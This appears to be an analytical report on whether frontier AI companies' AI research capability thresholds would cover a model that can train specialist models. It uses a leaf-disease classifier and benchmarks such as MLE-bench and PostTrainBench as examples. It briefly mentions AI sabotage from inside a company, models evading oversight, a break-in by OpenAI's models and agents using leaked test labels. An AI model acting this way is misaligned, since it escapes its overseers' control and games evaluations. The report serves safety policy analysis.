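# Applied machine-learning engineering and frontier AI research in AI companies' capability thresholds

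## Training a specialist model and doing frontier AI research

Applied machine-learning engineering uses known methods to train, fine-tune and validate a model for a defined task. It usually produces a specialist model, which does one narrow job, such as identifying the disease on a leaf. Frontier AI research aims to improve the most capable general AI models, which includes choosing what to try and showing that it works at large scale. AI models now do some of both kinds of work as agents, working in steps with tools such as a code editor, a terminal and graphics processors. An agent's scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, a memory and a procedure to follow.

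Many AI companies have committed to adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Twelve companies published or updated documents containing such commitments in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A domain threshold concerns one hazardous field, such as biology or cybersecurity, and an AI research threshold concerns the ability to automate or speed up AI research. Thresholds can limit how companies use their own models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company found preliminary evidence in August 2026 that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, and from then on its staff could run Astra only in higher-security research environments.

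A model might be able to build a capable specialist model without crossing its developer's AI research threshold. This matters for safety because a specialist model can itself be hazardous. An agent that knows little about a dangerous field might still train a second model that is strong in it, for a user who could never have done so alone. How likely that is depends first on how different training a specialist model is from doing frontier AI research.

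### A leaf-disease classifier from start to finish

Suppose a farm adviser has 10,000 photographs of tomato leaves, 500 from each of 20 farms. Each photograph is labelled as healthy or as showing one of four diseases. The adviser wants a phone app that picks the right label at least 90% of the time on photographs from farms not used in training. Before training starts, this target fixes the possible answers, the number to maximise (the share of photographs labelled correctly) and the pass mark.

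Next the engineer splits the data by farm. Fourteen farms (7,000 photographs) are used for training, three (1,500) for comparing versions of the model, and the last three (1,500) are kept for the final test. Photographs the model never trains on are called held-out data. Splitting by farm makes the test stricter than shuffling all the photographs together, because the model can't rely on the soil or light of a farm it has already seen. *Lightweight Vision Transformer Compression for On-Device Plant Disease Detection* (Kumar, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) reports an even stricter test of a real classifier for chilli leaves. The classifier was trained on photographs from one Indian village and tested on photographs from two villages and three phone models that had supplied no training data. It was right 95.13% of the time.

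The engineer then picks a pretrained model, whose long first training somebody else has already paid for. In this case the model was trained on a large, general collection of everyday images, from which it learned edges, textures and shapes that are useful in many later tasks. In *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) got 99.13% from a pretrained network and 80.67% from one they trained from scratch, though the networks also differed in design, so the whole gap can't be attributed to pretraining. Pretraining also reduces the number of labelled images needed. In *A100*, Das, Afreen and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on three million unlabelled farm images and then taught it 44 classes of crop disease and healthy plant. It reached 99.02% with about 41,600 labelled photographs and 86.10% with only 418.

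Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model for its new task. The engineer replaces the last layer with one that has five outputs, so that the model gives each label a probability. For every training photograph, the program computes a loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 1.61 if the model guesses blindly among the five labels (*p* = 0.2) and 0.11 if it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. The program changes the model's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, to lower the average loss. If it updates the weights after every 100 photographs, one pass through the 7,000 takes 70 updates and ten passes take 700. This can be done without a data centre. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned their model, which has 86 million weights, on a laptop.

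The engineer chooses the size of each nudge and the number of passes by trying several combinations and keeping the one that does best on the 1,500 comparison photographs. Small gaps in score between combinations mean little. Kumar and colleagues tried four alternatives to their recipe and none beat it, but the recipe scored 96.05% in that comparison and 95.13% in the main result, a difference of seven photographs out of 760. Programs could do much of this tuning before language-model agents existed, an approach called AutoML.

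The engineer now opens the last 1,500 photographs for the first time. Say the model gets 1,425 right, or 95%, which is enough to pass. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,500), about 0.6 percentage points, so the plausible range is roughly 94% to 96%. The real range is wider because 500 pictures from one farm resemble each other.

The result may be inflated, so a careful engineer now looks for leakage, meaning any route by which information about the test answers reached the training. Near-duplicate photographs are a common route, and *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) lists them among the causes of over-optimistic scores. If the adviser had filed one batch under two farms, so that 300 test pictures were copies of training pictures and the model got all of them right, its score without those copies would be 1,125 out of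 1,200, or 93.75%.

A model may also learn real patterns in the photographs that have nothing to do with disease, which is harder to spot. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, took the most popular public collection of leaf photographs and kept only eight background pixels from each. A simple classifier using those pixels alone still picked the right one of 38 classes for 49.0% of held-out pictures, compared with 2.6% by chance, probably because the photographers shot different diseases in different conditions. The held-out pictures share this flaw, so exposing it requires photographs from elsewhere. Noyan notes that an earlier classifier by Mohanty and colleagues dropped from 99% on this collection to 31% on other online pictures. Molhi and colleagues checked for the problem by blanking out parts of each image. Their final model scored 96.62% on leaves without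 backgrounds and 23.58% on backgrounds without leaves. The second score was still above the 6.7% expected by chance, partly because the leaf's outline remained visible after the blanking.

Training a specialist model is mostly routine, but it requires its own kind of judgement, because the hard part is doubting a good score.

### Work on a frontier model

Frontier researchers have to choose their own research targets. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, four of whom had worked on large language models at leading companies or on leading open models. They described forming hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results in a loop, often returning to an earlier step when something broke. Six stressed that the choice of hypothesis matters enormously, although it takes little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging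 took most of their time.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher thinks that a new way of filtering training text will improve the company's next model. The change lowers the loss by 1.0% on a very small model, 0.6% on a model ten times larger and 0.4% on one a hundred times larger. The next full model will be a thousand times larger still. The gain may level off or vanish, or the change may make the model worse, and three noisy measurements are not enough to tell which. Discarding ideas that fail on small models is also risky. One of the five researchers whom the research organisation Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said that some methods work only at scale, and gave the example of training on human ratings of a model's answers, which may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2 but works for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

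An idea that survives these trials has to go into a very large training run with other researchers' changes. OpenAI describes a process in which researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the winning ideas into a core run. A failure at any of these points can hold up the rest. Managing a large run takes its own skills, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that people who monitor one rely on rules of thumb and improvised interventions. Owen's interviewees who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a task, while those who worked at large scale called it a serious challenge.

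### Where the two overlap

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, breaks frontier work down much more finely. It borrows its method from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. It sorts more than sixty tasks at frontier AI companies into six phases and rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement). The leaf-disease job fits the same phases, but the work in them is very different.

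| Phase | Leaf-disease classifier | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | The adviser has already chosen the goal | Which ideas deserve scarce computing power, and when to drop one |
| Design | A standard model and a standard recipe | A method or an experiment that may have no precedent |
| Build | A short training program and 10,000 photographs | Changes to a huge body of code, new datasets, new evaluations |
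| Run | One machine | Large clusters that need watching and repair |
| Analyse | One accuracy figure and a search for leakage | Whether a small gain is real and will last at scale |
| Communicate | A note to the adviser | Findings, feedback and decisions across teams |

The two kinds of work overlap most in the build phase. Code that loads data, trains a model, logs the loss and compares versions looks much the same for a leaf classifier as for a small experiment at an AI company. This similarity is part of why Epoch AI decided against sorting its tasks by stage of training, since writing experiment code would have appeared under every stage.

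Applied machine-learning engineering and frontier AI research can both involve further training of a pretrained model. Post-training gives such a model particular skills or behaviour, and fine-tuning a leaf classifier is a modest operation of the same sort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of frontier progress to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use. Somebody who fine-tunes a model may therefore be doing either kind of work.

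If engineering takes most of a researcher's hours, an agent that does only engineering could still speed up research enough to matter for an AI research threshold. Owen showed the interviewees two test tasks, including fixing a hard bug in code for graphics processors. Six of the eight predicted that AI able to handle similar work would significantly accelerate AI research. The sceptics objected that the tasks were too simple, or that real research is more open-ended. Whether such an agent would meet a company's threshold therefore depends largely on whether the threshold concerns replacing researchers or only speeding up their work.

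### What keeps them apart

The adviser supplied a goal and a way to score it. Epoch AI similarly contrasts fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model with coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. In September 2026, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

In the applied job, each combination of settings gets a score as soon as its short run ends, so an agent has time to try many that fail. Frontier researchers also get quick results from small experiments, but the result they most want comes from the large run. Most of the researchers in the Forethought interviews named the running time of experiments as the main limit on progress, even in a hypothetical company with 900 times its present thinking capacity.

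Frontier research needs far more computing power than training a specialist model. A laptop was enough for the chilli classifier, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading general model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments, such as testing whether a method scales, rather than on final training runs. One of Forethought's interviewees said that fine-tuning uses a small fraction of a company's computing power and is limited more by talent than by machines, so a company with plenty of AI labour might produce many more specialised models. This is one person's guess about a hypothetical company, but the reasoning applies more widely. An agent that supplies the talent removes the main limit on building specialist models, but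 frontier research is still limited mainly by computing power.

Novelty is the least clear-cut difference. The recipe for a leaf classifier is public, and thousands of people have followed it. A frontier method may have no published precedent, and two of Owen's interviewees added that much of the know-how, such as how to deal with faults in a large cluster, is never published. But an applied project can also need invention when its data are scarce or unusual. When Das and colleagues fine-tuned their model on tidy laboratory photographs, it scored 99.96%. The same procedure gave 64.89% on about 2,300 noisier pictures from natural conditions, and there is no standard method for closing that gap.

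These differences also make the applied job easier to test. A test designer can reproduce most of it by giving an agent a dataset, a scoring rule and a few hours on a graphics processor. Choosing a research direction is much harder to test, and Chan and colleagues found that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out generating and ranking research ideas.

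## What the companies' thresholds say

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a safety policy that contains an AI research threshold, and each has revised its policy at least once. Each company writes its own policy and decides when a model has reached a threshold. If a model can build specialist models but can't improve frontier ones, whether an AI research threshold applies to it depends on what a few phrases in the policy cover.

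### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), which took effect on 18 December 2023, graded "model autonomy" from Low to Critical, partly by the kind of work a model could do. One way for a model to reach Medium was to carry out "well-specified coding tasks" in a small, standalone set of code. High required "open-ended, novel ML tasks on a production ML codebase", meaning the large body of code that a company works with, and the tasks had to be a significant step towards the model improving itself. OpenAI's example was a change to its own code that trains a new model on very varied data to make it better at editing code. One way to reach Critical was to do AI research with no human involvement, such as finding and confirming a way to get twice as much out of the same computing power.

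OpenAI dropped the sample task sixteen months later, in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. This version has a separate category for AI self-improvement, in which a model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' baseline in 2024. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with researchers who already had the previous one, every step might look too small for any model to reach the threshold.

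Critical now means that a model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator, which should appear early, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

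OpenAI does not define its leading indicator. The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that models already outperform people at narrow tasks, so OpenAI should give a criterion if it means something different. The objection is strong because the lagging indicator is met only after progress has run at five times the old speed for months, which is too late to make up for a vague leading indicator.

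OpenAI may soon replace this wording. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, and Constantin (2026) described the plan as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A break-in by OpenAI's models at another company and evidence of Astra's cyber capabilities prompted the plan, so it is unclear whether the new text will address AI self-improvement. Two weeks after the announcement, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still rating Astra under the existing framework.

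### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has changed its threshold more often than OpenAI has. Its first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for models that can replicate themselves and adapt without human help, but none for AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in force from 15 October 2024, added a threshold for AI research. A model would reach this threshold if it could "fully automate" the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or if it could bring about a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is the growth in computing power used for training, with better methods counted as extra computing power.

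On 31 March 2025 Anthropic made these alternatives separate levels, AI R&D-4 for the entry-level researcher and AI R&D-5 for the dramatic acceleration. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, includes a calculation for AI R&D-5. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. It estimated that better algorithms contributed a further 2.8-fold a year and improvements made after pretraining a further 3-fold. Multiplying the three gives about 35-fold a year. AI R&D-5 requires two years of such growth in a single year, which is 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

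The same policy also set a lower checkpoint, which a model reached if it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic could rule out both AI R&D levels without further tests if a model fell short of this checkpoint, and would begin testing for the levels if the model reached it. The checkpoint was much closer to applied machine-learning engineering than either level was.

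Anthropic explained that AI R&D-4 was meant mainly to address the danger of AI systems sabotaging the company's work from inside, and wrote that these scenarios generally don't depend on anyone stealing the model. The level was not designed for customers who use a model to train a second, hazardous one.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It set the threshold at research fast enough to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed, and Anthropic acknowledged, that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 (2026), in force from 2 April, settled on the rate of improvement. This condition is harder to meet, because twice as much research work does not necessarily bring twice as much progress when experiments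 still have to wait for computing power.

The newest wording comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July. A model can cross the threshold in either of two ways:

- It could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.
- Anthropic sees or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

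Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, at double the rate it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

Version 3.4 made the second route narrower. Suppose the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly was ninefold a year, and that people working without AI would now manage only threefold, but AI tools bring the total back up to ninefold. Ninefold is 3 × 3, so AI has doubled the rate of progress, and under version 3.1 the model could cross the threshold. Version 3.4 rules this out because it also requires progress at double the fastest earlier rate, which here means 9 × 9, or 81-fold, a year. Anthropic reasoned that if the overall pace is steady, it may stay steady. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

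AI R&D-5 therefore remains in a stricter form, but AI R&D-4 has no real successor. Anthropic now compares a model's research ability with that of the whole research staff instead of one entry-level researcher, and it has dropped the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. A separate threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" now covers sabotage. That threshold depends on how heavily an organisation relies on a system, how much access the system has and whether it has a moderate capacity for acting on its own, so research skill does not trigger it. Anthropic concedes that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter safeguards, but version 3.4 contains none.

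### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Google has published four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* since May 2024. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, contains two "critical capability levels" for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if, at roughly comparable cost, it can take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable.

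Google doesn't define "substantially". If a new generation of models normally takes 20 weeks, Anthropic's doubling would cut that to ten weeks and OpenAI's Critical level would require four. Google's acceleration level might apply at 15 weeks or only at five. That level also depends on what has already happened, so a model that nobody has used for AI development can't have reached it. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to get some warning.

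Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", which cover risks that are significant but not severe. For biological and other weapons, the tracked level is a milder form of the critical one, with the same kind of help to an attacker but less harm. The tracked level for machine-learning research covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. Research ability itself still has no tracked level. This mismatch arose when Google merged its earlier misalignment category with the one for machine-learning research.

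Google may judge its research levels partly by how much its own AI work has sped up. It reasons that no other group is likely to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does. This argument is reasonable for frontier models but weaker for specialist models, because somebody with unusual data and a single purpose could easily put more effort into one narrow field than Google ever has.

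### One hypothetical model against every clause

Suppose a hypothetical model called Trainer is given a dataset, a scoring rule and a graphics processor. It nearly always produces a specialist model that works on held-out data, and it checks for leakage. It could do the whole leaf-disease job and write code for small experiments, but it can't choose a good research direction, find changes that improve frontier models or keep a very large training run going.

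| Threshold | Status | Does Trainer trigger it? | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medium autonomy (2023) | Replaced | Yes | Well-specified coding in a standalone set of code |
| OpenAI, High autonomy (2023) | Replaced | Unclear | The example fits, but "open-ended, novel" does not |
| OpenAI, Critical autonomy, research part (2023) | Replaced | No | AI research done fully autonomously |
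| OpenAI, High self-improvement (2025) | Current | Unclear | A "research engineer assistant" for every researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator (2025) | Current | No | "Research-scientist" |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator (2025) | Current | No | A new generation in a fifth of the time |
| Anthropic, two-to-eight-hour checkpoint (2025) | Replaced | Unclear | A "wide range" of software tasks |
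| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (2025) | Replaced | No | "Fully automate" a researcher's work |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (2025) | Replaced | No | Two years of scaling in one |
| Anthropic, staff replacement (2026) | Current | No | The "entire set" of scientists and engineers |
| Anthropic, doubled progress (2026) | Current | No | Double the fastest earlier rate |
| Google, acceleration level (2026) | Current | Unclear | "Substantially", with no number |
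| Google, automation level (2026) | Current | Unclear | "Any team" |
| Google, tracked level (2026) | Current | No | Stealth and awareness of its situation |

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's threshold gives the same results as AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, because its alternatives became those two levels. The only level Trainer clearly triggers is OpenAI's old Medium level, and OpenAI allowed itself to release models at that level.

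It is hard to say whether Trainer meets OpenAI's old High level. Trainer could probably train a model that edits code, which is a specialist model by most definitions, if somebody supplied the data and a test. But the work in OpenAI's example takes place in the company's own code and contributes to the model's self-improvement, and neither is true of training a leaf classifier.

Google's automation level depends on whether "any" team means every team or just one. If one is enough, a group at Google that adapts existing models to a single field might count, and Trainer might be able to replace it. If the level requires every team, Trainer falls far short. Google's reasons for the level favour the stricter reading. Google warns that somebody with such a model and enough computing power could quickly reach capabilities far beyond its other critical levels, and automating one group that fine-tunes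 models would hardly make that possible.

The acceleration level is unclear for a different reason. Trainer can't improve frontier models itself, but it could save time for the people who do. Small savings across a large company might speed up AI progress slightly, and Google gives no figure that would rule this out. The effect would probably be too small to call substantial, because computing power still limits how many experiments researchers can run.

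### Whether "research engineer" already covers applied work

The gap may be narrower than it appears in the table. Research engineers prepare data, write training code, fine-tune models and compare results, and Trainer does all of these. Owen's interviewees spent most of their time on engineering, so a model that took over much of it might help OpenAI's researchers as much as a good assistant would. In that case, the current High level already covers applied machine-learning engineering.

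If an assistant gets as much done as the researcher, the pair produces twice what the researcher produced alone. If a model instead does a share *s* of the researcher's work almost instantly, the researcher spends time only on the rest, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). This factor is 2 when *s* is 0.5, but only 1.25 when *s* is 0.2. Leaving aside the time needed to check the model's work, Trainer would therefore match the assistant if applied engineering took up about half of an average researcher's time in 2024.

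The tasks Trainer can do probably made up less than half of the work at OpenAI. The engineering that Owen's interviewees described included faults in large clusters and other problems of scale, which Trainer can't handle. OpenAI's definition also refers to "every OpenAI researcher", so greatly helping the few who fine-tune small models would not be enough to reach High. OpenAI chose that level as a sign that AI self-improvement may be starting to speed up, and a skill useful mainly to outside customers would not be such a sign. Trainer is therefore probably below High, but the definition includes no way to measure its share of the work, so another reading is possible.

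The same argument fails for Anthropic. Its current threshold mentions Research Engineers by name, but a model must be able to replace them and the Research Scientists together. A model that could do all the engineering and none of the science would not count as a substitute for the staff.

The companies' older definitions were closer to applied work than the current ones. OpenAI's old High level and Anthropic's checkpoint both described tasks, which testers can give a model before anyone uses the model at work. The current AI research thresholds mostly describe the replacement of whole teams or a change in the pace of the field. These outcomes are closer to the harm the companies fear, but a model can become good at training specialist models long before either happens.

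### Whether a domain threshold would apply instead

The gap would matter less if a domain threshold applied to Trainer. Suppose a person with little training in biology uses Trainer to build a specialist model in a hazardous area. OpenAI sets its High level for biology at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats. Anthropic's threshold is whether a system can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use biological weapons, and Google's is whether it gives an advantage to actors with low to medium resources. These definitions all concern the result for the user, and none of them excludes help that comes through a second model.

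It is less clear which model the dangerous capability belongs to. Trainer does the training, but the data and the pretrained model may come from elsewhere, so a company could argue that the capability belongs to the specialist model. But the specialist model falls outside Google's framework, which covers only models with "significant generality". However, Google intends to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model". The phrase appears in a passage about scaffolds and extra computing power, so it most likely refers to the frontier model with added tools, but read literally, it also covers a specialist model that the frontier model trained.

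In its 2023 policy, OpenAI planned to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. These tests would measure what a specialist model made from OpenAI's own model can do, but not what OpenAI's model could do by fine-tuning someone else's model.

Anthropic's current AI research threshold is also broader in principle than in practice. Its full name is "Automated R&D in key domains", and its examples include energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. Trainer might speed up robotics research far more than frontier AI research, because a good specialist model can be the main result in robotics. For now, however, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because progress there is easier to assess, and both ways of meeting the threshold refer only to AI research.

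Google comes closest to naming the danger. It recommends stronger security at the acceleration level because unrestricted access to such a model could help an attacker reach "yet more powerful models and other critical capabilities". An attacker who used Trainer to build a specialist model for weapons research would fit that description, but the recommendation applies only to a model that has already sped up AI progress.

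## Tests of applied machine-learning engineering

Trainer is hypothetical, but researchers can measure how close real agents come to it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, includes two tests of applied machine-learning engineering and three of research tasks in its evidence on AI self-improvement. Scores on the applied tests are therefore evidence about an AI research threshold as well as about the applied job.

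### MLE-bench

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 past competitions into a test for AI agents. They estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of them in under two hours, not counting time spent training models. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and the remaining 15 would take longer. One of the easier competitions involves identifying diseases on apple leaves, which is very similar to the leaf-disease job.

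The agent receives the competition's description and data, works alone for up to 24 hours and submits a file of predictions for the held-out cases. Its machine has one Nvidia A10, a modest graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. The agent can use a tool to check the file's format but not its score. It must make its predictions with a model it has built, and it may not look up other people's solutions. Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret, so Chan and colleagues usually set aside a tenth of the public training data as a new test set.

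The agent's score then earns a medal if it would have earned one in the original competition. The cut-offs depend on how many teams took part. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) gives the example of a competition to recognise bird sounds, in which 81 teams took part and gold went to the top eight, requiring an AUC of 0.935. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Kaggle gives medals to the top 40% of a field that small, or 32 teams. In a competition with 1,688 teams, gold goes to the top 13 and only the top 10% get any medal. The headline result is the share of attempts that win a medal of any colour, so a bronze among 81 teams counts as much as a gold among 1,688.

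In October 2024 the best combination on MLE-bench was OpenAI's o1-preview model in a scaffold called AIDE, which won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. With eight tries at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of the competitions. Agents did well where a familiar method worked but had trouble finding bugs and recovering from mistakes. Chan and colleagues offered MLE-bench as a measure for the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They believed a model able to solve a large fraction of it could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks.

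### Scores in late 2026

Agents now solve most of the 75 competitions. The highest reported score on the full set is 78.2%, from *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Two agents from different companies took turns working on the same files. Each began its turn with an empty memory and ran a few experiments before handing over to the other. The pair had six hours on one A10 GPU, a quarter of the time allowed in 2024, and never saw a test score. A month later, *Pro2 Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48 hours, each from a single run. Its agent lists the problems that seem to be limiting the model it is building, then tests one remedy at a time.

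Some published figures use a more generous count. In *ScienceFlow* (2026), an agent won a medal in at least one of three runs in 54 of the 75 competitions (72.0%). An agent with a 50% chance of a medal in each run would have an average medal rate of 50%, but it would win at least one medal in three runs in 87.5% of the competitions (1 − 0.5³). The 78.2% figure is stricter because it is an average over runs.

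The top entry on the leaderboard of OpenAI's *MLE-bench* page scores 77.78%, but OpenAI marks it for known leakage. The best unmarked entry scores 61.33%. OpenAI adds the mark when developers admit that their agent used leaked test labels, so an unmarked entry may also have used them. A developer who posts as warlockee (2026) reports in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* that OpenAI later paused new entries. In the same post, warlockee claims 20 medals in the 22 easiest competitions, known as MLE-bench Lite, but leaves out a competition on taxi fares, blaming a faulty grader for the missing medal, and counts one that is not on OpenAI's list. On the official 22, warlockee would have 19 medals, or 86.4%.

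Faults in the test can also inflate scores. OpenAI lists known problems in 11 of the 75 competitions, and in four of them the files given to the agent reveal test answers. In one of the four, the agent has to predict which requests for a free pizza on an internet forum succeeded, and the data include the name of the person who gave the pizza, if known. These leaks can't explain most of the rise since 2024, because winning all four competitions through them would add only 5.3 percentage points (4 ÷ 75).

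Memorisation is harder to rule out, because the competitions are public and models may have read winning solutions during pretraining. Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise, and the medal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. This suggests that GPT-4o did not rely much on recognising the competitions, but newer models have had two more years of public solutions to learn from.

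### How much depends on the scaffold

In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o won medals in 0.8%, 4.4% or 8.7% of attempts, depending on which of three scaffolds it ran in. The best scaffold, AIDE, kept prompting the model to improve its solution, while the other two sometimes stopped within minutes. In *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), a system won medals in 40.9% of the Lite competitions on one pass, and in 77.3% after several phases in which it stored skills for reuse. Some of that gain may come from having more attempts.

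Specialised scaffolds seem to matter less as models improve. Li and colleagues ran two versions of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 16 of the competitions, using DeepSeek's general scaffold and three scaffolds that other researchers had designed for machine-learning engineering.

| Scaffold | Time limit | Medal rate, older model | Medal rate, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 6 hours | 16.7% | 77.1% |
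| ScienceFlow | 24 hours | 25.0% | 68.8% |
| MLEvolve | 12 hours | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 24 hours | 6.3% | 37.5% |

Two of the three specialised scaffolds helped the older model, but the newer model did worse in all three, even though they gave it two to four times as long. A company that tests a new model in an old scaffold could therefore badly underestimate it. A customer can get most of this skill from a standard product without building special software. Even alternating between two agents added at most 5.8 points to the better agent's solo score, so the better agent in the record-setting pair probably reached at least 72% by itself.

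### MLE-Bench Revised

Medal rates become less informative as agents improve. In one competition to detect cactuses in aerial photographs, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. According to *MLE-World* (2026), an agent that scores 0.99996 there ranks at the 87.7th percentile and gets no medal. Medal rates can also rank agents in a different order than average percentile does. In the same paper, one agent won gold twice as often as another (11.8% against 5.9%) but ranked 10.4 percentile points lower on average.

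For the Astra system card, OpenAI used MLE-Bench Revised, a new version with 72 problems. It kept the original tasks that gave the most information about a model's ability. It replaced uninformative tasks and saturated ones, on which models score too high for the test to separate them, with problems from 2025 and 2026, such as the Arc Institute's Virtual Cell Challenge. A model is less likely to have read solutions to these newer problems.

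An agent may now submit up to three times and see its test score each time, which makes the test somewhat easier than the real job. Suppose an agent trains three leaf classifiers that are all truly 95% accurate, and each test score has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. The best of three independent scores will be too high by about 0.85 standard errors on average, or 0.5 points. The inflation is smaller in practice, because the three models are tested on the same photographs and make many of the same mistakes. The bigger advantage is that the agent can learn from a poor first score that its own validation is wrong, and then submit again. An engineer who uses the final test data only once would discover the problem too late.

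OpenAI also replaced the human leaderboards. It first runs a scaffold that uses extra computing power on each problem to produce a set of strong solutions. It then gives an agent without that scaffold a percentile rank among those solutions. If the agent's solution beats 130 out of 200, it scores 65. This scale has no human reference point, so its scores can't be compared with medal rates.

OpenAI charts the results without discussing Astra's performance. It calls the new test "closer to saturation, but also more signal-bearing" than the original. The greater saturation is surprising because OpenAI had removed the saturated tasks. One possible reason is that faulty or crowded competitions held down the old medal rate regardless of the agent's ability. The three submissions would also raise scores. Whatever the reason, the test may soon be too easy to separate new models, even with problems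 from 2026.

### PostTrainBench

In most MLE-bench competitions, the agent makes predictions about images, text or tables. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), it has to post-train a language model, which is closer to the work of an AI company. The study used four open base models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights. Base models come straight from pretraining and follow instructions poorly. The agent had ten hours on one H100, a powerful data-centre processor, to raise one model's score on one of seven benchmarks. The benchmarks include school mathematics, programming and function calling, which means turning a request into a correct command for another program. The agent had internet access but no starting code or training data.

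In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Google model's programming. Opus collected about 203,000 training examples and wrote a filter to remove any that contained the test problems. Training timed out after almost six hours, when it was only 38% complete. Opus then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the resulting model solved 28.7% of the test problems. A last round with up to 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The base model had solved none of the 20 problems on which Opus first tried it. The run took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 for Opus, plus up to about $30 for the processor.

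The models trained by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March 2026, averaged 23.2% across all benchmarks. The base models averaged 7.5%, and the versions that their developers had post-trained for general use averaged 51.1%. Much of the agent's gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Base models reached 18.1% without training when the prompt contained a few worked examples. The average is weighted so that closing the whole gap on any benchmark adds the same amount. With these weights, about 60% of Opus 4.6's gain came from function calling and graduate-level science questions. Its models got 25.5% of the science questions right, about the same as guessing among four answers.

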